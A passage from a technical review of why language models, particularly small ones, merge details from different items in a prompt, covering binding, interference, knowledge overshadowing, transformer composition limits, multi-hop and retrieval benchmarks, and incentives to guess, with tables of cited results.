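Ravulapalli and colleagues report accuracy by model size for their test with noun-action pairs. Choosing at random among the eight listed actions would be correct 12.5% of the time.

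| Qwen2.5 | Correct | Pythia | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.3% | 410M | 10.9% |
| 1.5B | 44.7% | 1B | 22.6% |
| 3B | 35.6% | 1.4B | 25.9% |
| 7B | 57.1% | 2.8B | 37.4% |
| 14B | 97.9% | 6.9B | 23.0% |

Larger models did better overall, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 1.5-billion one, and the largest Pythia model did worse than one less than half its size. Training can matter as much as size. OLMo-2-7B got 68.7% right, while the same-sized version trained further to follow instructions got 94.3%. The individual figures are also rough. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.1% in this comparison but 76.1% in a separate set of runs on what the paper describes as the same task.

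A model may answer wrongly because it never formed the binding, or because it formed the binding but failed to use it. The researchers trained probes to read the right action from each model's internal state. On the trials a model got wrong, its probe was right about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models. The figure was 65% for OPT-1.3B but only 9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, no better than guessing. On these trials, probes generally did better for more accurate models. So the weakest models seem to lack the binding, at least in a form a simple probe can read, while somewhat better ones often have it but still name another action.

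They then pushed the model's internal state towards the action the probe had read, without giving the model the right answer. On a version of the task with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tried. Pythia-1.4B went from 32.3% to 75.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B gained only 11 points. A shortage of room to store bindings can't explain errors that disappear this way. It also can't explain binding errors in models that handle the rest of a task correctly. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, no model picked the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong person or item.

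### Interference from similar items

Interference is the loss of accuracy when similar items in the same prompt compete to be recalled. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured it with a method from human memory research. The model read a shuffled stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley", in which each of 46 categories took between 3 and 400 values in turn. It then had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At low and moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category.

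In one version, accuracy fell even though the prompt stayed the same length and only the number of categories in the question changed, so longer prompts were not the cause. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories and right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. If the same holds for bullets, a paragraph that covers many people has more details to get wrong than a short answer, and each one is more likely to be wrong. However, this extreme case had at least 125 values per category, far more competition than any list of notes would create.

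Telling models to forget the earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 values per category. It worked better to insert a fake exchange before the last stretch of entries, in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered. This made the earlier entries look like a finished task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per category as it normally did on 30 to 45. Wang and Sun also compared four models with versions that reason step by step before answering, and only one improved, which suggests that a shortage of reasoning ability is not the main cause of interference.

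Among 30 open models in this study, larger ones resisted interference better, but maximum input length made no significant difference. Size class and maximum input length together explained 26% of the variation in resistance between models. The link between size and resistance was much stronger among models with similar maximum input lengths.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) got a different result in a larger study, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Model size explained 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for latest values, and the 6% may be chance. They suggest that their sample included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total overstates those models' effective size. A more basic problem is that the sizes of closed models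 are estimates. The paper lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters, which is very unlikely to be right.

Meta publishes the sizes of its Llama models, so they give a cleaner comparison. Each score below is the sum of a model's accuracy across all the loads, and the maximum is about 188.

| Model | First values | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |
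| Llama-3.2-3B | 113.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |

The smallest models recalled the latest values far less accurately than the 8-billion-parameter model, which did worse than the 70-billion one. But the 405-billion model scored the same as the 8-billion one, so an analysis of all 39 models together could easily miss a real disadvantage among the smallest. Even the comparison among smaller models needs some caution, because Llama-3.2-3B gave none of the first values correctly when each category had three values, but 76% of them when each had 300. Interference would lower accuracy as values were added, so something else, perhaps the format of its answers, must have affected its score.

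Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers to the question about latest values. The model gave another value from the right category in 56.1% of them, no value in 42.5%, a value from a different category in 0.7%, and a value that appeared nowhere in the prompt in 0.2%. Wang and Sun, however, saw invented values become common at the highest loads. An answer from the wrong category is the nearest equivalent to a merged fact. Such answers were rare, but the categories made the mistake easy to avoid, since nobody would expect "moraine" to be a kind of visual art. The experiment has no condition like the staff list, where Leeds and Porto are both workplaces and only the names show which is whose.

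A newer type of test plants several near-identical items in a long conversation. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the user repeatedly makes similar requests, and the model must reproduce one particular response, such as the third of four poems on the same subject. The published version has two, four or eight such items, and the model must track their order to pick the right one, according to *TrajLong* (2026). *ATLAS* (2026), a set of long-text tests, includes only the eight-item version because it is the hardest and best separates strong models from weak ones.

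*LongForge* (2026) reports MRCR results for a current small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after training on each of eight datasets. With the best dataset, the model scored 32.0 out of 100 with two similar items, 20.6 with four and 14.8 with eight. It also scored lower with eight items than with two after training on each of the other datasets. A recent small model therefore still loses accuracy as similar items multiply, though these conversations ran to about 256,000 tokens, thousands of times the length of a typical bullet. The paper tested only one size of model on them, so the results don't show that a larger model would lose less accuracy.

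### Pairings that were common in training

Competition can come from training as well as from other items in the prompt. In knowledge overshadowing, a common association suppresses a rarer one. For example, OLMo-7B named men as female AI scientists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on artificial data to find out what makes this worse. They used pairs of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and made one statement in each pair more frequent.

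Their measure is a ratio. The numerator is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, which is an error. The denominator is how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. This ratio rose in line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- how many times more often the common statement appeared in training
- how long the whole prompt was compared with the words that made it different
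- how many parameters the model had.

In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", rules out a politician. The second quantity, the ratio of the prompt's length to that of its distinguishing part, is therefore 7, and the model answered "Kim Jong Un". The researchers then used the pattern to predict error rates for models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate.

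Errors increase with the third quantity, model size, which is evidence against the idea that details get mixed up because the model is small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so absorb rare cases into common patterns. But the size effect looks modest in their earlier experiment from 2024, which tested five Pythia models on artificial data. The average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. The three in between were all at 78% or 79%. When the common case was 100 times as frequent as the rare one, the smallest model made slightly more errors than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). The much wider gap between Pythia-410M and Llama-2-7B on questions about dates may therefore be due in large part to differences between model families.

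The same pull could affect an assistant that reads its notes in the prompt, if a note goes against a familiar pattern. Suppose the notes have one bullet for Ines Duarte, who worked in Leeds, and another for Tomas Reid, who worked in Porto. Duarte's Portuguese name would make the model more likely to place her in Porto. That error would count as a merged fact because Porto appears in Reid's bullet, even though the cause lay in training. This is a guess about bullets, but there is some evidence that familiar patterns can override the prompt. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive. When the words "a dead cat" appeared within a longer description of the box, it gave 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive.

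A test called NQ-Swap gives models passages that contradict what they learned in training. Two small models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B, gave the passage's answer only 8.5% and 12.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then tried a method that hides words in the prompt one at a time to find any that the model gives too little weight, and favours answers that depend on those words. The scores rose to 26.8% and 27.7%, so both models still got more than 70% of the questions wrong.

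## Joining facts from separate fragments takes reasoning steps

One explanation for merged facts is that small models can't reason well enough to combine several notes. A small model may have too few internal steps to work out which person a note or question refers to, or too little capacity to keep similar alternatives apart while it does so. It may also fail to notice that none of the notes supplies the link it needs, and fill the gap with whatever details they contain.

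If capacity is the cause, larger models should merge facts less often. A small model should also merge them less often if it writes out its reasoning before answering, because each written word gives it another round of computation and a place to store an intermediate result.

### Two facts, one answer

Suppose the firm's assistant has these four notes:

- Ines Duarte reports to Tomas Reid.
- Tomas Reid works in Leeds.
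- Karim Haddad reports to Mara Olsen.
- Mara Olsen works in Bergen.

Suppose a user asks, "In which city does Ines Duarte's manager work?" This is a multi-hop question, which a model can answer only by joining two or more separate facts. It has to find Duarte's manager, Reid, and then find that Reid works in Leeds. Mathematicians call this function composition. If *g*(*x*) is the manager of person *x* and *f*(*x*) is the city where *x* works, the answer is *f*(*g*(Duarte)). The question is difficult because it never mentions Reid. "Bergen" would be a merged fact, because a different manager works there.

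Pronouns can also require composition (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*). The word "it" may refer to a phrase such as "this problem", which in turn refers to something in an earlier sentence.

But many false merges happen when the model doesn't need to join facts. In the first staff example, the model placed Duarte in the Leeds office even though her own bullet listed Porto. It only had to look up one fact, so a shortage of reasoning steps can't easily explain the mistake.

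### A theorem about one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions if the lists that describe them are long enough. Their bound uses four quantities:

- *n*, the number of entries in each list (here, the number of people)
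- *H*, the number of attention heads in the layer
- *d*, the number of values that each head outputs
- *p*, the precision of each value in bits.

The layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*

where the logarithm is to base 2. Let *R* be the difference between the two sides. Over all possible lists and questions, the layer then gives a wrong answer with a probability of at least *R* / (3*n* log *n*).

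The proof counts how much information the heads can pass on. When the layer starts processing the question, nothing yet connects Duarte with Reid, so the heads can't single out the note about where Reid works. They have to pass on a summary of where everyone works. Each of the *H* heads contributes *d* values and one total, at *p* bits each, so the summary has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. Recording an arbitrary city for each of *n* people, with *n* cities to choose from, takes *n* log *n* bits. If the summary has fewer bits than that, at least two different lists of where people work produce the same summary. The layer then gives the same answer for both lists, although they place at least one person in different cities.

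Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, and each outputs 128 values, usually with 16 bits of precision. The left side is therefore 32 × (128 + 1) × 16 = 66,048 bits.

| People in the list | *n* log *n*, in bits | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | none |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | none |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 16.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 32.0% |

The bound starts to apply at about 5,300 people. This figure takes *d* to be the output dimension of one head, as the proof does, although the printed theorem calls *d* the embedding dimension. With the model's full embedding width of 4,096, the threshold would be about 124,000 people. The bound would apply to a list of 20 people only if the layer were tiny, with perhaps one head that outputs four values. The error rate that the bound guarantees never exceeds one third, however long the list.

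So the theorem gives no reason to expect a 7-billion-parameter model to mix up the managers of 20 people, but it doesn't guarantee success either. The proof lets the layer compress the list as efficiently as possible, while real attention only takes weighted averages, which Peng and colleagues consider a very poor way to encode a list. Real layers may therefore fail on much shorter lists.

The theorem limits how much information one layer can carry to one position, and this limit is not specific to joining facts. Peng and colleagues note that the same argument applies to a single look-up, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if the answer has to come from the last token.

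### Models with many layers

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and a later layer can use what an earlier one computed. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that a model with *L* layers can't compose *L* functions in sequence if *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*), where *n* is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, even a very small model can compose them.

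This result is important in theory, but the numbers are far outside any practical range. For the head sizes of Llama-2-7B, *Hdp* is 65,536. With only two such layers, the limit applies to prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

Short chains of facts need few layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes how to build a transformer that follows *k* links with about log₂ *k* + 2 layers, or three layers for two links and five for eight. By this measure, any small model in common use has more than enough layers to find the city where Duarte's manager works.

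A model may have enough layers for a task and still not have learned to use them for it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the second half of a model's layers contributed much less than the first half. That work also found no evidence that models used later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions. Another study cited in the paper found no systematic difference between model sizes in the share of layers used.

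### What an unrelated chain does

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the question about Duarte's manager. They wrote six templates, each with two linked facts and an unfinished conclusion. One gives the genus of a species and the family of that genus, then begins a sentence that the model has to complete with the species' family. They filled the templates mainly with invented terms and common first names, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Then they added a second pair of facts about other things and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct next word.

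Llama-2-7B could do the task when the prompt contained only the relevant pair. Adding one unrelated pair halved the probability of the right answer on every topic. With up to five pairs, the right answer was about as probable as the final item of any other pair. The model apparently produced the right kind of word but chose at random which pair to take it from. A random choice produces a merged fact half the time with two pairs and four times out of five with five pairs.

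Guo and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with three layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of symbols that contained five pairs of linked facts. In each pair, the linking item appeared twice, at the end of the first fact and at the start of the second. Over about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to use this repetition to rule out the linking items and guess at random among the five possible answers, which were the final items of the pairs. It could not yet tell which pair an answer belonged to.

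After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. It now worked in three stages, one per layer. Applied to the staff notes, the first layer marks "Reid" with the name before it, "Duarte", and marks "Leeds" with "Reid". The second layer finds the item marked "Duarte", which is "Reid", and the third finds the item marked "Reid", which is "Leeds".

Llama-2-7B seems to have stopped at the guessing stage, but further training got it past that stage. Guo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one unrelated pair. Afterwards it usually answered correctly even with five pairs, although the training prompts had only two. This is strong evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model is large enough to join two facts.

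The experiment doesn't show whether larger models guess less, because the other models tested were about the same size. With one unrelated pair, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. With more pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer a higher probability, and OLMo-7B gave it a lower one. All were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and they had to answer without writing any reasoning. An assistant that answers from notes would normally use an instruction-trained model, which may do better.

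*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related result for facts that a model learned in training. It put two linked facts in the same training document and varied the text between them. Related text made little difference to accuracy. Facts about three unrelated sets of names lowered it, though it stayed above chance. In both studies, the harmful additions had the same form as the facts that the model needed. Bullets in a staff list usually share a form in the same way.

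### Small models on multi-hop questions

HotpotQA is a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The version used by Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adds eight irrelevant paragraphs for every two relevant ones. They tested three small models on 1,200 questions, with a search system choosing the text for each prompt. The prompt asked the models to work step by step, and to decline if the text was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with about 95% of its grades. These are the results with the better of two search methods:

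| Model | Correct | Unsupported answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

When they answered, Gemma (2 billion parameters) was wrong 77% of the time, Qwen (4 billion) 25% and Llama (8 billion) 26%. Llama did no better than Qwen despite being twice its size, but Qwen is about a year newer than the other two, which may have made up for its smaller size. The grading had no separate category for merged facts, so an unsupported answer could also be an invented detail or a misreading of one paragraph.

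Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, took more care to separate the use of documents from stored knowledge. They replaced the key fact in each document with a placeholder and filled it with several values in turn, so a model that answered from memory would give the same answer each time and usually be wrong. The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions in three groups. Filtering questions require finding one fact among distracting documents, combination questions require several facts, and reasoning questions require a conclusion that no document states.

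The filtering questions test whether a model can keep similar alternatives apart. Tan and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models five distracting documents and varied how similar these were to the right one. On the Chinese questions, all four models scored about 95% when the distractors were about unrelated things. When four of the five were about close relatives of the right item, such as another event in the same series, the scores diverged:

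| Qwen2.5 model | Unrelated distractors | Mostly similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 95.3% | 83.9% |
| 14B | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| 32B | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| 72B | 95.6% | 94.2% |

The smallest model lost 11 points, while the largest lost just over one. This is the best evidence here that size helps a model keep similar items apart. The effect was weaker in English, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 points and the 72-billion-parameter model lost 1.5. The scores don't record what the wrong answers were, but given these distractors, many were probably details of a related item.

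One of the published errors is clearly of that kind. GPT-4o was asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The date in the right document was 9 November 1786, but the model answered 7 October 1783, which was the date of a Bobby McFerrin performance in another document. The dates are placeholders, which is why a living singer has one from the eighteenth century. Since GPT-4o is a large model, this mistake is not limited to small ones.

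On the combination questions, small models did fairly well when they had to report the same attribute for two related items, such as the host countries of the 2016 and 2020 Olympics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1% on these, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 84.0%. The gap was wider on questions about a general topic whose answer was spread over several documents, where the models scored 28.6% and 54.5%. (The caption describes these results as English, but the totals match the Chinese ones.) The Olympics question is closer to a list of staff than the general-topic questions are. A model could fail the general-topic questions just by leaving something out.

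The scoring may also overstate the models' accuracy. One of its two methods only checks for keywords, so, like the scoring in AmbigDocs, it would miss an answer that swaps the two host countries.

### Does writing out the reasoning help?

Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Tan and colleagues ran them both ways, which allows a comparison between adding reasoning and adding parameters. These are the English scores:

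| Model | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.0% | 48.5% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9% | 56.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, direct answer | 83.2% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, written reasoning | 88.4% | 76.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, direct answer | 84.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, written reasoning | 90.7% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.0% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

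On combination questions, written reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, while quadrupling the model's size without written reasoning raised it by five. With reasoning, the 8-billion model outscored the 32-billion model without reasoning on all three groups, and it came within about two points of the 32-billion model with reasoning. Tan and colleagues also read the written reasoning and concluded that it helped models sort through distracting documents, while models that answered directly tended to pick a misleading one.

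The Chinese results are less one-sided. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on combination questions from 47.8% to 67.5%, above the 59.5% the larger model scored when answering directly. But on filtering and reasoning questions, the smaller model with reasoning still did slightly worse than the larger model answering directly.

The capacity explanation predicts this, but one result fits it less well. If the main problem were too few steps, writing before answering should help most with questions that need several steps. In English, however, the reasoning questions gained only seven points, much less than the combination questions. Some reasoning questions depend on facts that the documents don't contain, such as Harvard's membership of the Ivy League, and writing can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The larger gain on combination questions may come from something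 simpler, such as listing every relevant document first, which would prevent omissions more than mergers.

Other results suggest that small models don't always benefit. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop sets, including HotpotQA. With a single search and no special method, it gave exactly the right answer 17.3% of the time. They also tried five methods that break a question into parts and alternate between reasoning and searching. Four scored lower, from 7.8% to 12.5%. The fifth scored 17.9% but failed to finish about 43% of the questions. Sengupta and Wang think small models are poor at breaking questions down, so early mistakes bring in irrelevant text and later steps build on it. They note that one of the four weaker methods works well with models of 32 or 70 billion parameters.

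The paper's own method scored 20.2%. In this method, the model first answers from memory, then searches for text related to that answer, and finally reasons at length about what it found. Across the 1,500 questions, the last two stages corrected 163 wrong answers and made 71 right answers wrong. Because those stages add both new text and reasoning, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

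The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differed. The placeholder benchmark put the documents in the prompt, so the model only had to reason about them, while the methods that did badly required the model to plan its own searches. An assistant that receives a fixed list of notes is more like the first case, so written reasoning will probably help it, though this isn't certain. When Wang and Sun measured interference among similar items, step-by-step reasoning helped only one of four models. On RAMDocs, the set of questions that mixes namesakes with false passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for reasoning scored lower than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

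None of these experiments measured how often facts were merged with and without written reasoning. According to *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), no earlier study had tested whether written reasoning helps more as the number of linked facts rises. In theory, written reasoning should make long chains much easier. Chen and colleagues showed that a model with a single layer can compose *L* functions if it writes down *L* intermediate results. For the question about Duarte's manager, writing "Duarte reports to Reid" would turn a two-step problem into a simple look-up. It would also let a developer check the link, although a model that writes "Duarte reports to Olsen" will probably then give the wrong city.

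### When no note supplies the link

Suppose the note about Duarte's manager is missing. A model should respond that the answer isn't in the notes, but it may still answer "Bergen" because Olsen is the only manager it can find. In one failure that Sengupta and Wang describe, Qwen2.5-7B had to identify a 1940 film in which a particular actor had appeared. It couldn't recall the film, its search returned text about a different film, and it connected that one with the actor.

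Large models have made similar mistakes. In January 2024, Peng and colleagues told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard that Alice is Bob's younger sister and that Bob is Tim's elder brother, then asked whether Alice is younger than Tim. These facts aren't enough to tell, since they establish only that Alice and Tim are both younger than Bob. All three models answered yes, even though they could reason step by step. The researchers chose only a few examples and the models are now old, so this shows only that neither size nor written reasoning was enough to prevent the error at the time.

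In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on capacity. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. If four cities are equally likely to be the answer, guessing earns 0.25 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

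Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point and guessing among four cities loses half a point on average, so a model trained under this rule would do better to decline. They argue that the incentive to guess also affects models that search for documents, whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

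The HotpotQA results show that small models do decline to answer when instructed to, but how often depends on the text they retrieve. With the weaker search method, Qwen3 4B declined 52.9% of the questions and gave unsupported answers to 9.3%. With the better one, it declined 34.8% and gave unsupported answers to 16.0%. Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question with the weaker method, but gave unsupported answers to 30.8% with the better one. Better search also produced more correct answers from all three models, but text close to the subject seems to have made them more likely to answer even when they couldn't join the facts correctly. For a system that answers from notes, this is a reason to check whether the linking note is present, since closely related notes may make a gap harder to detect.

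The incentive to guess and limited reasoning probably affect different parts of the process. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which never had the later training that rewards confident answers, split its probability almost evenly between the two chains of facts. An even split is a reasonable expression of uncertainty about which chain is relevant. Kalai and colleagues note that base models' probabilities often match how likely their answers are to be right, and that later training can disturb this. The incentive to guess can explain why an assistant then states one of the two answers without any sign of doubt. It can't explain why the model failed to separate the chains, a failure that a small amount of training on the task corrected, or why a model would move Duarte to Leeds when her own bullet gives Porto, since that answer required no guessing.

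## What small models do with retrieved passages

A model can merge details from retrieved passages only if it takes details from them. Four experiments from 2026 tested how well small models use such passages. In all four, the model gave a short answer about one subject instead of writing a paragraph. None of the researchers counted merged facts, but in two of the experiments they sorted wrong answers by type, which gives some idea of how many could have been merged.

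### When the text contains the answer

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and half from the multi-hop set HotpotQA.

Each model first answered without any text, so that Pandey could separate the questions it already knew from those it didn't. It then answered with passages from an ordinary search, and again with a passage that was certain to contain the words of the correct answer. Pandey found such a passage for 756 of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four models that took the full test. (Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, took a shorter one.)

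| Model | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, answer in text | Known, ordinary search | Known, answer in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B answered only 14.6% of the unknown questions correctly, even when the passage contained the answer. It also got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without a passage. Across known and unknown questions, a passage containing the answer raised its accuracy from 18.5% to about 22.7%, while ordinary search results lowered it by about three points.

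Allowing the model to ignore the text made almost no difference. In a smaller test with ordinary search results, Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.0% when instructed to use the text and 12.5% when allowed to fall back on its own knowledge. It scored 19.5% with no text at all.

A program then sorted the four models' 2,588 wrong answers from the runs in which the text contained the answer. The most common type was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage. These made up all of the smallest model's errors, 64% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, 73% of the 3-billion model's and 61% of the 7-billion model's. For example, asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that it is "a large body of water". Refusals were the next most common type for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, at 20% and 24% of their errors. Neither a refusal nor an answer that uses nothing from the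 prompt can be a merged fact.

### Which category would include merged facts

The closest category is "wrong entity", for answers that name the wrong person or thing from the passage. It accounts for 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors, or roughly 50 answers. In Pandey's example, the model was asked who directed *Schindler's List* and answered "Liam Neeson". Neeson starred in the film, so a single passage about it could easily have contained his name and the director's, which would make this a single-source error. If the model had taken another film's director from a different passage, the answer would have been a merged fact, but it would probably have received the same label.

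Some merged facts could also be among the "unrelated" answers. Pandey put the passage with the answer first but doesn't state how many others followed it. If others did, and the program compared each answer only with the first passage, a detail from a later one would have looked unrelated. If none did, the model had no separate passages to merge. So the 8% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on merged facts.

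### Why 14.6% is probably too low

Pandey used exact-match scoring, which accepts only the expected answer with no extra words. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, a model that wrote "between 1887 and 1889" in a full sentence got no credit, because the expected answer was "1889". Counting such answers as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Strict scoring may also exaggerate how many known answers the models got wrong because of the retrieved text. A model that writes "1889" from memory, but a full sentence when it has a passage to cite, would be marked wrong the second time even if the sentence included the right date.

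Compression is a less likely explanation. Pandey ran the four models at 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which can reduce accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B, which ran at 16 bits, also did worse with search results, scoring at most 17.5% on 200 questions, compared with 24.0% without them.

The choice of passages is a bigger problem. Pandey's program looked for any passage that contained the words of the answer, whether or not it answered the question. A passage about a football match might mention Denmark without placing Jutland there. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the article that answered a given question was usually missing. The better of Pandey's two basic search methods put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 38.2% of the Natural Questions set and 30.6% of the HotpotQA set, yet the program found one for 756 questions, or 75.6% of the total.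 For more than half of those 756, the passage was one that the better search method had ranked below 20th. Many of these passages probably mentioned the answer in another context, and a model that refused to answer from them was right.

Pandey acknowledges that some of the mentions may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point. But if more than half of the passages were unhelpful, dropping 15% would leave most of the unhelpful ones in.

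Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used questions from the same two sets, but with passages that the sets' creators had marked as supporting the answer. The study tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all compressed to about 4 bits. On 532 of the questions, the models gave exactly the right answer between 53% and 73% of the time with these passages, although they could answer only 12% from memory.

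Those conditions were easier than Pandey's. All five passages in the prompt supported the answer, often because Setiawan had repeated the same one, and the 532 questions were easier than average. But even on the full set of 1,000 questions, the models got roughly half right. When Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with related ones that lacked the answer, accuracy on the questions the models attempted fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. Small models, even compressed ones, can evidently use a passage that answers the question. Pandey's results are therefore weak evidence that small models ignore retrieved passages, and merging remains possible.

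### Competition at a fixed length

Adding passages to a prompt makes it longer and also adds text that competes with the right passage, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by changing the passages while keeping their number the same. They tested Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about Wikipedia text.

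Every full prompt had 20 excerpts of 50 words each, and only one excerpt contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the other version, the researchers kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with excerpts ranked much lower. The two versions were almost the same length, so if length were the only problem, the replacement would have made no difference.

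| Excerpts in the prompt | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the answer | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| The same one and 19 strong competitors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| The same one, 4 strong competitors and 15 weak ones | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Competition does some harm of its own. Weaker competitors raised the share of exactly correct answers by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen, though the gain for Qwen could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 9.5 points. The share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere rose by 7.0 points for Phi-2 and 9.0 for Qwen, and neither gain is likely to be chance.

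The amount of harm is harder to determine. Phi-2's score fell 28 points with 19 strong competitors, and weakening 15 of them recovered only six. Length can't explain all of the remaining 22 points, because four strong competitors remained and the weak ones were still real text with names and dates. Wordy answers also explain part of the loss. With 19 strong competitors, Phi-2's output contained the right answer 70.0% of the time but matched it exactly only 24.5% of the time.

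The gain in Qwen's exact answers disappeared when the excerpts were 80 words long instead of 50. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the right one easier to recognise. If so, competition may be a bigger problem for bullets of ten or fifteen words than for ordinary chunks, especially when the bullets leave out the name. This extrapolates from one model, though, and the scores count an answer taken from a competing excerpt the same as any other wrong answer.

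### Rival statements about the same thing

A more artificial test separates competing sentences about other subjects from those that contradict the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The rest of the prompt was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences of the same form with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.

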